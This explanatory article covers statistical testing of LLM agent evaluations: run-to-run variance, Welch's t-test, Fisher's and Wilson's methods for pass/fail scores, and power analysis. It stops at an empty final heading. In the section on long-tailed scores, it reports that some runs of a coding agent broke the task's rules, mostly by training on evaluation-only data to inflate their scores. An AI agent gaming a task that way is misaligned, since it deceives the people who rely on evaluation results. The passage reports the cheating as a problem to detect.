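# Statistical significance in LLM agent evaluations: trial counts, Welch's t-test and simulated trials

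## What is being compared when agents are run many times

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it look things up, edit files, place orders or send messages to finish a task. Developers often test agents in a simulator, which is software, often another LLM, that stands in for the people, tools or market an agent would meet in real use. An agent does better on some attempts than on others, so developers run each agent many times, compare averages, and report results such as "agent A is significantly better than agent B (p < 0.05)". Whether that claim is justified depends on what varied between attempts and on what they mean by "better".

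A trial is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark run is one pass of an agent through all the tasks, which yields one overall score.

In an invented example, two agents work in a simulated shop, where software plays the customers and keeps the stock records, and every trial ends with a score from 0 to 100. The mean score, which is the sum of the scores divided by the number of trials, is 62 for agent A and 55 for agent B. The standard deviation describes how far single trials typically land from the mean (formally, it is the square root of the average squared distance). It is 6 for A and 12 for B, so B is worse on average and less steady. If the scores follow a bell curve, B would still beat A in about 30% of comparisons between one random trial of each.

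### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so two runs from the same prompt should match word for word.

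Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two such runs on a programming task, adding a method to a component of the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a trivial difference in phrasing can lead to a different plan.

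The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A model's token probabilities are computed from very long sums. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up the additions. The same request can therefore be rounded slightly differently at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

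This usually changes nothing, but it matters when two tokens nearly tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In two answers to the same question, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. They ran four fairly small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across the twelve, the worst-affected model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Each problem in that set moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation.

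The two accounts disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues point to the order in which parallel computations finish, while Thinking Machines argues that this order plays no part when a model generates text and that the main cause is the changing load on the server. Comparing two agents doesn't require settling this dispute. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the same dependence on batching in November 2026.

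Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. A developer who lowers the temperature to reduce variation between runs may therefore be measuring the agent at a setting that nobody plans to use.

Factors outside the model can also change a trial's result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, plugin errors, slow or rate-limited web services, and the retry and timeout rules in the software that runs the trial. In the paper's experiments, a query that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could turn a success into a failure without any change in the agent.

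Simulated users add randomness through their own token sampling, and they also make mistakes. In τ-bench, a family of customer service benchmarks, an LLM plays the customer from a private script. Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked in *UserProxyBench* whether it followed the script. One simulated customer gave its name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. Another said it was turning off Airplane Mode on its phone, but the simulated phone stayed in Airplane Mode. About 24% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded contained some breach of the script. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 4 of 194 conversations, but it counts only errors serious enough to make the task fail. The most common breach in Jain and Sandhu's data, volunteering information too early, barely changed how often the agent passed, though it saved the agent about one tool call per successful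 conversation.

Finally, grading can add randomness. A program that compares the final database with the expected one will return the same verdict each time, but many benchmarks use an LLM as the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, the judge graded the same finished transcripts three times. One agent's success rate came out as 41.5%, 40.4% and 41.9%, a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Three complete reruns of that agent had a standard deviation of 0.70 points, although it should be larger than 0.79 because a complete rerun includes the judge's randomness plus everything else. Three repeats are probably too few to tell the two apart.

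### From scattered scores to a p-value

Suppose the developer of the shop agents ran each one 36 times, and no trial influenced another. If she repeated the whole experiment, the means would not be exactly 62 and 55 again. The standard error is the expected spread of an estimate, such as a mean, over such repetitions. For independent trials, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, which gives 6/6 = 1 point for A and 12/6 = 2 points for B. With nine trials each, it would be 2 and 4 points. Running more trials reduces the standard error but not the standard deviation, so B's scores would still vary as much from trial to trial.

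A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same true mean and the seven-point gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. For the same means and standard deviations, Welch's t-test, a common test for two groups with different spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.003 with 36 trials per agent and about 0.14 with nine.

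Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value falls below a cut-off chosen beforehand, most often 0.05. With that cut-off, and if the test's assumptions hold, 5% of comparisons between equally good agents will give a significant result, which is called a false positive. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size. If the true gap in the shop is seven points, a comparison with nine trials per agent has a power of roughly 30%, so it would miss the gap about seven times in ten. A p-value of 0.14 from such a small experiment is therefore poor evidence that the agents are equally good.

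A confidence interval gives a range rather than a yes-or-no result. If the experiment were repeated many times, intervals calculated the same way would contain the true value in a stated share of the repeats, usually 95%. For the shop with 36 trials per agent, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points.

As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.003 therefore doesn't mean there is a 0.3% chance that the agents are equal. Calculating that chance would require knowing how plausible a difference was before the experiment.

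Suppose a team tries 100 changes to an agent, and 90 of them have no effect. With a cut-off of 0.05, about four or five of those 90 will look significant. If the power is 80%, so will about eight of the ten useful changes. More than a third of the team's significant results will then be false positives.

The 95% in a confidence interval is also easy to misread as a 95% chance that A is better. It means that, over many experiments, about 95% of the intervals the method produces would contain the true lead. The particular interval from 2.5 to 11.5 either contains the true lead or it doesn't. Statisticians can compute intervals that do have a stated probability of containing the true lead, but Greenland and colleagues note that these require further assumptions about which effect sizes were likely before the experiment. Both kinds of interval and the p-value also depend on a sound experiment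 and analysis. A small p-value can come from a real difference, from trials that were not independent, or from a developer who tried several analyses and reported the best one.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found both misreadings to be widespread, including among researchers and people who teach statistics. In some of the surveys, the answer scored as correct was wrong.

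### Three meanings of "A is better than B"

Even a correctly interpreted p-value doesn't specify which tasks and conditions the "true" means average over. The narrowest interpretation is that A would win again on the same tasks in the same simulator. The only uncertainty is then rerun noise, the variation in score when the same agent repeats the same tasks under the same settings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the corresponding quantity for question-answering tests prediction noise, and points out that an evaluator can measure it directly by changing the random seed and asking again. With enough repetitions, an evaluator can make this uncertainty as small as they like. That is sufficient for a developer who only wants to check that each new version still handles a fixed set of shop scenarios.

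Usually, though, people want to know whether A would win on new tasks of the same kind. This adds the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. If A happens to be good at refunds and the test is full of refunds, A can win every rerun and still lose on a different set of customers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) then splits into two parts:

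$$\text{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\text{variance between questions} + \text{variance between attempts at one question}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

In Miller's worked example, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly across questions from 0 to 1. With one attempt per question, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from randomness in the attempts. Repeating the same questions many times shrinks the variance from randomness toward zero but doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of questions.

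That calculation assumes the tasks are a fair sample of the work of interest, but benchmark builders rarely sample tasks that way. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, imagine an agent that solves one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the second does, the same agent's rate is 65%. Running more attempts doesn't correct a task mix that differs from the work of interest.

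The distinction can change whether two models differ significantly. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. In the shop example, if the 36 trials were reruns of a single scenario, the interval from 2.5 to 11.5 applies only to that scenario. If each trial used a freshly drawn scenario, the standard deviations already include the variation between scenarios as well as between reruns.

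The broadest claim is that A would win with real customers. This adds simulator error, the gap between an agent's expected results in the simulator and in real use. One way to look for it is to replace the simulated user with people while keeping the agent and the scoring rule the same, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does on 165 τ-bench tasks. Another is to change the simulated user. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed and tried seven different LLMs as the customer, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They ran each task only once per simulated customer, so rerun noise explains some of that spread, but it can hardly explain all fifteen points over 375 tasks. At most one of the seven averages can equal the score the agent would get with real customers, and the scores don't show which. The shop's p-value of 0.003 doesn't account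 for simulator error either, because all 72 trials took place in one simulator.

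## How Welch's t-test works and when its error rates hold

The shop developer's p-values, 0.003 with 36 trials per agent and 0.14 with nine, came from Welch's t-test. The test divides the difference between the two means by the standard error of that difference, then converts the ratio into a p-value.

### The calculation for ten trials per agent

The ratio is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

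where $\bar{x}$ is an agent's mean score, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of trials. Each $s^2/n$ is the squared standard error of one mean. For independent groups of trials the squared standard errors add up, so the bottom of the fraction is the standard error of the gap.

Suppose the developer ran ten trials of each agent. The squared standard errors are 36/10 = 3.6 for A and 144/10 = 14.4 for B. They sum to 18, whose square root is 4.24. Agent A's seven-point lead is therefore 7/4.24 = 1.65 standard errors.

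If she knew the true standard deviations, and the scores followed a bell curve, two equally good agents would give a ratio beyond ±1.96 in 5% of experiments. But she only has estimates from ten trials, and when an estimate comes out too small, t comes out too large. The t-distribution allows for this. It looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, and a number called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are: the less data there is for estimating the spread, the fewer the degrees of freedom and the heavier the tails. Welch's test uses the Welch–Satterthwaite approximation:

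$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

With ten trials per agent, $\nu$ lies between 9 and 18. It is 18 if both agents contribute equally to the noise and close to 9 if nearly all of the noise comes from one of them. In the shop example, B contributes 14.4 of the difference's estimated variance of 18, so the formula gives $\nu$ = 324/24.48, or about 13.2. At 13.2 degrees of freedom, the 5% cut-off for t is 2.16 instead of 1.96, and a t of 1.65 has a p-value of about 0.12. The 95% confidence interval is 7 ± 2.16 × 4.24, or about −2.2 to 16.2 points. The results are compatible with anything from B being about 2 points better to A being about 16 points better.

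The older Student's t-test assumes that both agents have the same true variance and pools their scores to estimate it. This assumption hardly matters when the agents have equal numbers of trials. Student's test gives the same t of 1.65 as Welch's, and with 18 degrees of freedom the p-value is again about 0.12. But when the noisier agent has fewer trials, Student's test gives p-values that are too small. If the developer ran A 30 times and B ten times, with the same means and standard deviations as before, the p-value would be about 0.02 with Student's test and 0.11 with Welch's. The pooled estimate comes mostly from A's steadier scores, so it understates the noise in B's mean. If two equally good agents had these spreads and trial counts, Student's test would find a significant difference about 15% of the time.

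When each trial scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, two agents with different pass rates almost always have different variances. An agent that passes half the time has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that passes 95% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.22. In the ten-run experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation of the benchmark score also varied, from 0.7 to 1.8 points across twelve agent settings, but ten runs give such imprecise estimates that twelve equally variable agents could show a similar range. Welch's test performs almost as well as Student's when the variances are equal, so there is little reason to use Student's. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that probe computer systems for security holes, recommends Welch's test as the default for comparing two versions of an agent, partly because it also handles unequal numbers of runs.

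Real agents can be much harder to separate than the two in the shop. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the improved program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each. On one model, the agent pi averaged 0.7456 with a standard deviation of 0.0125, leaving out one run that broke the task's rules, and OpenCode averaged 0.7403 with a standard deviation of 0.0096. Welch's test gives t ≈ 2.4, about 94 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.02. That p-value overstates the evidence, because this pair was picked after the scores were in for having the widest gap between two agents on the same model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of only three runs each, the weaker agent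 came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws, depending on the pair.

### A significant difference between two copies of the same code

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, used Welch's test to compare two sets of training runs of the same code. The code was a standard implementation of DDPG, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, and it controlled a simulated running robot. Each set, labelled "Algo1" or "Algo2", had five runs, each with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator). Algo1 scored clearly higher than Algo2, and the test gave a p-value of 0.031.

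A single false positive doesn't prove much against the test, since about one in twenty such comparisons should produce one. To find out whether the real rate was 5%, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, drew two random groups from them, tested the groups against each other, and repeated this many times. All the runs came from the same program, so every significant result was a false positive. They did this for groups of 2 to 21 runs. For small groups, Welch's test gave slightly more than 5% false positives. They suspected the shape of the scores, which seemed to have two peaks. A bootstrap test gave about 10% with fewer than ten runs per group. (A bootstrap test draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores, recalculates the gap each time, and reports a difference if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.)

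Agents are still commonly tested with five runs. For example, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page says the benchmark's headline score averages five runs per model, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Some researchers use even fewer runs. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) applies Welch's t-test to three run averages per side, as a deliberately conservative check alongside tests on 200 individual cases. Three runs per side give between 2 and 4 degrees of freedom, so a difference must be at least 2.8 to 4.3 standard errors, depending on the degrees of freedom, to count as significant. One model's run averages in that paper ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 under identical settings, and with that much noise the test would detect very few real differences.

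The same check works for an agent. If the shop developer plans to compare ten trials of A with ten of B, she can first run B 20 times. She randomly splits the 20 scores into two groups of ten, runs Welch's test, checks whether p is below 0.05, and repeats this a thousand times. About 50 significant results, or 5%, would be reassuring. If she gets 100, she can lower the cut-off until only 5% of the splits give a significant result. She should do the same for A, since its scores may have a different shape. To imitate a comparison between the two agents, she can subtract each agent's mean from its scores, so that both average zero, and then draw random groups from each.

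This check is limited because reshuffling 20 trials a thousand times adds no information beyond those 20 trials. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows how misleading repeated draws from one pool can be. The paper compared pairs of runs of the same agent using a test for pass-or-fail results on matched cases, and 3 of 52 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, close to the 2.6 expected by chance. A separate experiment repeatedly drew comparisons from one fixed set of runs per agent. In that experiment, 22.3% of comparisons were significant for one agent and 17.3% for another, because some pairs of those runs happened to differ. The paper warns against treating such percentages as the test's false positive rate. A larger pool, like the 42 runs in *How Many Random Seeds?*, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

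Even a sound test can also produce false positives far more than 5% of the time if it is given the wrong data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons. The differences between those runs were real, but a single run of each system couldn't show that the systems themselves were the same.

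### Scores with two peaks or a long tail

A year later, the same team compared six tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). They used three artificial distributions of scores: a bell curve, a curve with two equal peaks, and a skewed curve with a long tail on one side. They drew two groups with the same true centre, applied a test with a cut-off of 0.05, repeated this a thousand times, and counted the significant results. In some conditions, they doubled the standard deviation of one group.

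Besides Welch's, Student's and the bootstrap, the tests included a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the trials and counts how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. They also included the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the trials together and compares the ranks, and a variant that applies a t-test to the ranks. The table gives approximate false positive rates, which should be 5% for a test that works as intended.

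| Scores in the two groups | Welch's and Student's t-tests | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape (bell or two peaks), same spread | About 5%, slightly more for two peaks below 10 trials | About 5% | Too high below 5 trials | Far too high below about 40 trials |
| Both with two peaks, one spread doubled | Near 5% from 10 trials | Above 10% at every size | Near 5% from 10 trials | Too high in small samples |
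| Both skewed, one spread doubled | About 7%, even with 50 trials | 5% or less above 10 trials | About 7% | About 7%, more in small samples |
| Bell curve against skewed with doubled spread | About 10%, even in large samples | High, and worse with more trials | About 10% | About 10%, more in small samples |

The bootstrap doesn't require scores to follow a particular distribution, but it treats the few observed trials as the whole range of possible results. With five trials per group, the resampled gaps between groups are about 11% less spread out than the usual standard error implies. Unlike the t-distribution, the bootstrap also doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread. For bell-shaped scores, these two problems together raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to roughly 12%. In 2018 Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. In 2019 they raised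 that minimum to 50 and set a minimum of ten for the permutation test.

The Mann–Whitney test's failures are more surprising, because textbooks often recommend it for scores that don't follow a bell curve. It fails because it measures how often a trial from one group beats a trial from the other. Suppose one agent always scores 60 and another scores 100 in 60% of its trials and 0 in the rest. Both average 60, but the second agent wins 60% of the pairings, so with enough trials its advantage will be statistically significant on this test. Colas and colleagues equalized the medians rather than the means when they tested Mann–Whitney, but equal medians don't guarantee an even split of wins either when the two distributions have different shapes. Such a result is a mistake if the question is which agent has the higher average score, but not if the question is which agent would probably score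 higher in a single trial.

Welch's test had slightly fewer false positives than Student's throughout, and about the same power as the other tests once the samples were large enough for all of them to be reliable. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend it, with a stricter cut-off such as 0.01 when the scores may not be bell-shaped. The shop result with 36 trials per agent, at p = 0.003, would also pass that cut-off. Colas and colleagues also warn of false positives with fewer than five runs per side, but their own figures don't show this for bell-shaped scores. With so few runs of such scores, Welch's test mostly misses real differences. In their simulations with three runs per side, it gave a significant result only 4.6% of the time when the true difference was half a standard deviation.

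All of these scores represented reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, rather than LLM agents. The tests' behaviour carries over because a t-test uses only the scores themselves, whatever produced them. But each distribution shape may be more or less common among LLM agent scores. The team also ran two real algorithms 192 times each. When they aligned the centres of the two sets of scores, only the t-test on ranks produced too many false positives, and the excess was slight. The artificial conditions may therefore be harsher than most real comparisons.

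For LLM agents, how close the scores come to a bell curve depends on what counts as one score. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first version of the vending machine benchmark, reports that the best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule. Scores like that have a long lower tail or a second peak near zero. Jarmak expects the same of coding agents, which may either finish a job or fail early. A score that averages hundreds of tasks is much closer to bell-shaped, because good and bad luck on single tasks tends to even out. Bjarnason and colleagues applied a standard check for bell-shaped data to ten benchmark runs of each of their twelve agent settings, and eleven passed. Even if all the scores were perfectly bell-shaped, there would be a 46% chance of at least one failure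 among twelve settings. But they point out that ten runs are too few to detect moderate departures from that shape.

A long tail can also come from agents that cheat. In the flight delay experiment, five of the 52 runs of an agent called Hermes on one model broke the task's rules. Four of the five trained on data meant only for evaluation, and they scored far above every run that followed the rules. With all five included, Hermes averaged 0.7427 and OpenCode 0.7417. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed both agents' rule-breaking runs, OpenCode led by 0.7400 to 0.7379. A better statistical test would not have solved this, because someone had to look at the individual runs to find the violations.

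### When each trial only passes or fails

Many agent benchmarks record only whether a trial passed. For a pass rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ trials, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$$

The normal-approximation confidence interval for a pass rate relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve even when the single scores don't. The interval's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate and $n$ is the number of trials. If an agent passes all twenty of twenty trials, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if twenty trials were enough to rule out any failure. The interval also has zero width when the agent passes no trials, and for rates close to either end it can extend below 0% or above 100%. *Don't Use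 the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

Bowyer and colleagues also drew true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated many small benchmarks for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. They call the pattern "a fairly catastrophic failure". That seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions, but not for an interval of zero width. Developers also often run 10 or 20 trials of an agent rather than 100, where the intervals do worse.

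Several other intervals avoid the problem. The Wilson interval contains every true rate $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat{p}$, with the standard error calculated from $\theta$ instead of $\hat{p}$. If all $n$ trials pass, the condition is $1-\theta \le 1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, which simplifies to $\theta \ge n/(n+3.84)$. For 20 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, and for 10 out of 10, from 72% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities for the number of passes. For 20 out of 20, its lower limit is 83%, the rate at which 20 straight passes would happen 2.5% of the time. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

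A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible before the experiment and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + passes, 1 + fails). For 20 passes out of 20, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or Wilson's. Their main experiments favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true rates from the distribution it assumes. When they repeated the experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the usual intervals did.

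The same problem arises when comparing two agents. Suppose the shop developer also marks each trial as a pass or a fail, and A passes all ten of its trials while B passes seven of its ten. Welch's test takes A's variance to be zero, as if A could never fail, and gives a p-value of about 0.08. Fisher's exact test avoids estimating a variance. If the agents were equally good, all three failures in the 20 trials would fall in B's ten with probability 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 10.5%. Adding the equally extreme case where all three fall in A's ten gives a p-value of 0.21. If each agent has only three trials, and one passes all three while the other fails all three, Welch's formula divides by zero and t is infinite, while Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.10.

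Fisher's test never exceeds its stated false positive rate for independent trials, but this makes it conservative with small samples. For the same ten trials per agent, the Bayesian calculation, again treating all pass rates as equally plausible beforehand, gives a 95.5% probability that A is better. The two methods differ because they start from different assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian calculation whose prior takes one agent to be nearly perfect and the other nearly hopeless. In the shop example, that prior favours B, contrary to the data, and raises the chance that A is no better than B from 4.5% to 10.5%. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of −4 to 60 percentage points for the difference in pass rates.

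Fisher's test and Wilson's interval are already used to evaluate agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an existing tool, agentrial, that runs an agent many times, reports Wilson intervals and uses Fisher's test to detect whether a new version has got worse. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used Fisher's test to compare how often two models delivered a working program that followed the rules. The larger model did so in 144 of 156 runs and the smaller in 150 of 156. The p-value was 0.22, and they concluded that the failures were too few to call the larger model less reliable.

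### Matching the test to the score

The choice depends mainly on what each trial produces and on whether the developer cares about averages or about single contests.

| What each trial produces | Suitable method for independent groups |
|---|---|
| A number with a roughly bell-shaped spread, or an average over many tasks | Welch's t-test |
| A number with two peaks or a long tail, where the mean still matters | Welch's t-test with a cut-off of 0.01, after checking it on splits of one agent's trials |
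| A number, where the question is which agent wins more often | Mann–Whitney, with more than three trials per agent |
| Pass or fail | Fisher's exact test or a Bayesian comparison, with a Wilson interval for each agent |

With three trials per agent, an exact Mann–Whitney test cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level. Three A's and three B's can be ranked in 20 orders, so even if all of agent A's trials beat all of agent B's, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

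Scores that never vary need separate treatment. *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, often found identical scores in all twelve episodes of a game, because the agents always chose the most probable action. It uses Welch's test when both agents' scores vary, uses Mann–Whitney when only one agent's scores vary, and reports no p-value when neither agent's scores vary. Omitting the p-value is sensible, since two fixed scores can be compared directly, and the only open question is whether the agents' scores would differ if the games started from other positions. Mann–Whitney is a more doubtful choice when only one agent's scores vary, because the two groups' spreads are then as unequal as they can be. If the constant agent is deterministic, Welch's formula still works and tests whether the other agent's mean differs from a fixed number. If the agent only looks constant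 because it passed all of a few trials, its true variance is unknown, and Fisher's test is safer.

Every method in the table assumes that the two groups of trials are independent. If both agents attempted the same tasks, a paired test on the task-by-task differences is usually more precise.

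## How many trials a comparison needs

With ten trials per agent, A's seven-point lead in the shop gave a p-value of about 0.12. The developer could have used power analysis before running any trials to predict that such a small experiment would probably be inconclusive. Power analysis relates the number of trials to four other quantities: the gap to detect, the spread of the scores, the significance cut-off and the power.

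### The planning formula

If both agents have the same standard deviation σ and each gets n independent trials, the standard error of the gap between their means is σ√(2/n). Unless n is very small, the gap is significant at the 0.05 level when it lies more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Let the true gap be δ. Over many repeats of the experiment, the observed gaps form a bell curve centred on δ. If δ equals exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of that curve lies beyond the cut-off, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, only a fifth of the curve may fall short of the cut-off. A fifth of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In general,

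$$\delta = (z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where n is the number of trials per agent. The factor 2 is there because both means are uncertain. With a 0.05 cut-off and 80% power, the formula becomes n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ², which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round to 16σ²/δ².

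Because δ is squared, halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of trials. Doubling the standard deviation does the same. Stricter error rates require fewer extra trials. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more, and lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 50% more.

The shop agents have different standard deviations, so the sum of their variances, 36 + 144 = 180, replaces 2σ². To detect a true gap of seven points, the developer needs 2.80² × 180/49, or 29 trials per agent. The t-distribution's heavier tails raise this to about 30. With ten trials, her power was about one in three. She would need about 116 trials per agent to detect a gap of 3.5 points, and about 45 to detect a gap of seven points with a cut-off of 0.01.

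She could estimate the gap slightly more precisely with the same 60 trials by giving more of them to the noisier agent. The standard error is smallest when each agent's number of trials is proportional to its standard deviation, which here means 20 trials for A and 40 for B. The squared standard error of the gap is then 5.4, compared with 6 for 30 trials each.

For trials that only pass or fail, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Distinguishing a 60% pass rate from a 50% one takes (0.24 + 0.25) × 2.80²/0.10², or about 385 trials per agent, and slightly more with Fisher's exact test.

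### How much coding agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the spread for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back, and tested each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Ten benchmark runs of each of the twelve settings produced 60,000 trajectories, each the complete record of one trial.

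The best of the ten runs in each setting beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time, and many published improvements are of that size.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs of settings that differed only in temperature. The standard deviation rose in four pairs and stayed the same in two. None of the four rises is statistically significant on its own.

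The trajectories separated very early. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, on the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, nearly all of the trajectory came after the split. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, though they didn't test that.

They then used the planning formula to calculate how many benchmark runs each agent would need. Recomputing their figures for a 0.05 cut-off and 80% power gives the same results at the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed:

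| True gain | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These were open-weight models from 2025, but newer agents' scores don't necessarily vary less. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up 32 scientific programs and scored the share of running time they saved. Over three benchmark runs, the score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. Their first runs scored 47.2% and 45.2%, a gap of 2 points. If those standard deviations are right, detecting a true gap of that size would take about 51 benchmark runs of each agent, and every run allows up to eight hours on each of the 32 tasks.

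The smaller number of tasks probably explains part of the larger spread, as each task counts for about 3% of the score instead of 0.2%. But three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, an estimate of 2.5 points from three runs is consistent with a true value from about 1.3 to 16. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build web applications, similarly warns about its own three-run standard deviations. It also calculates them by dividing by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one, which makes them about 18% smaller than the usual estimate.

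### One or two runs per agent

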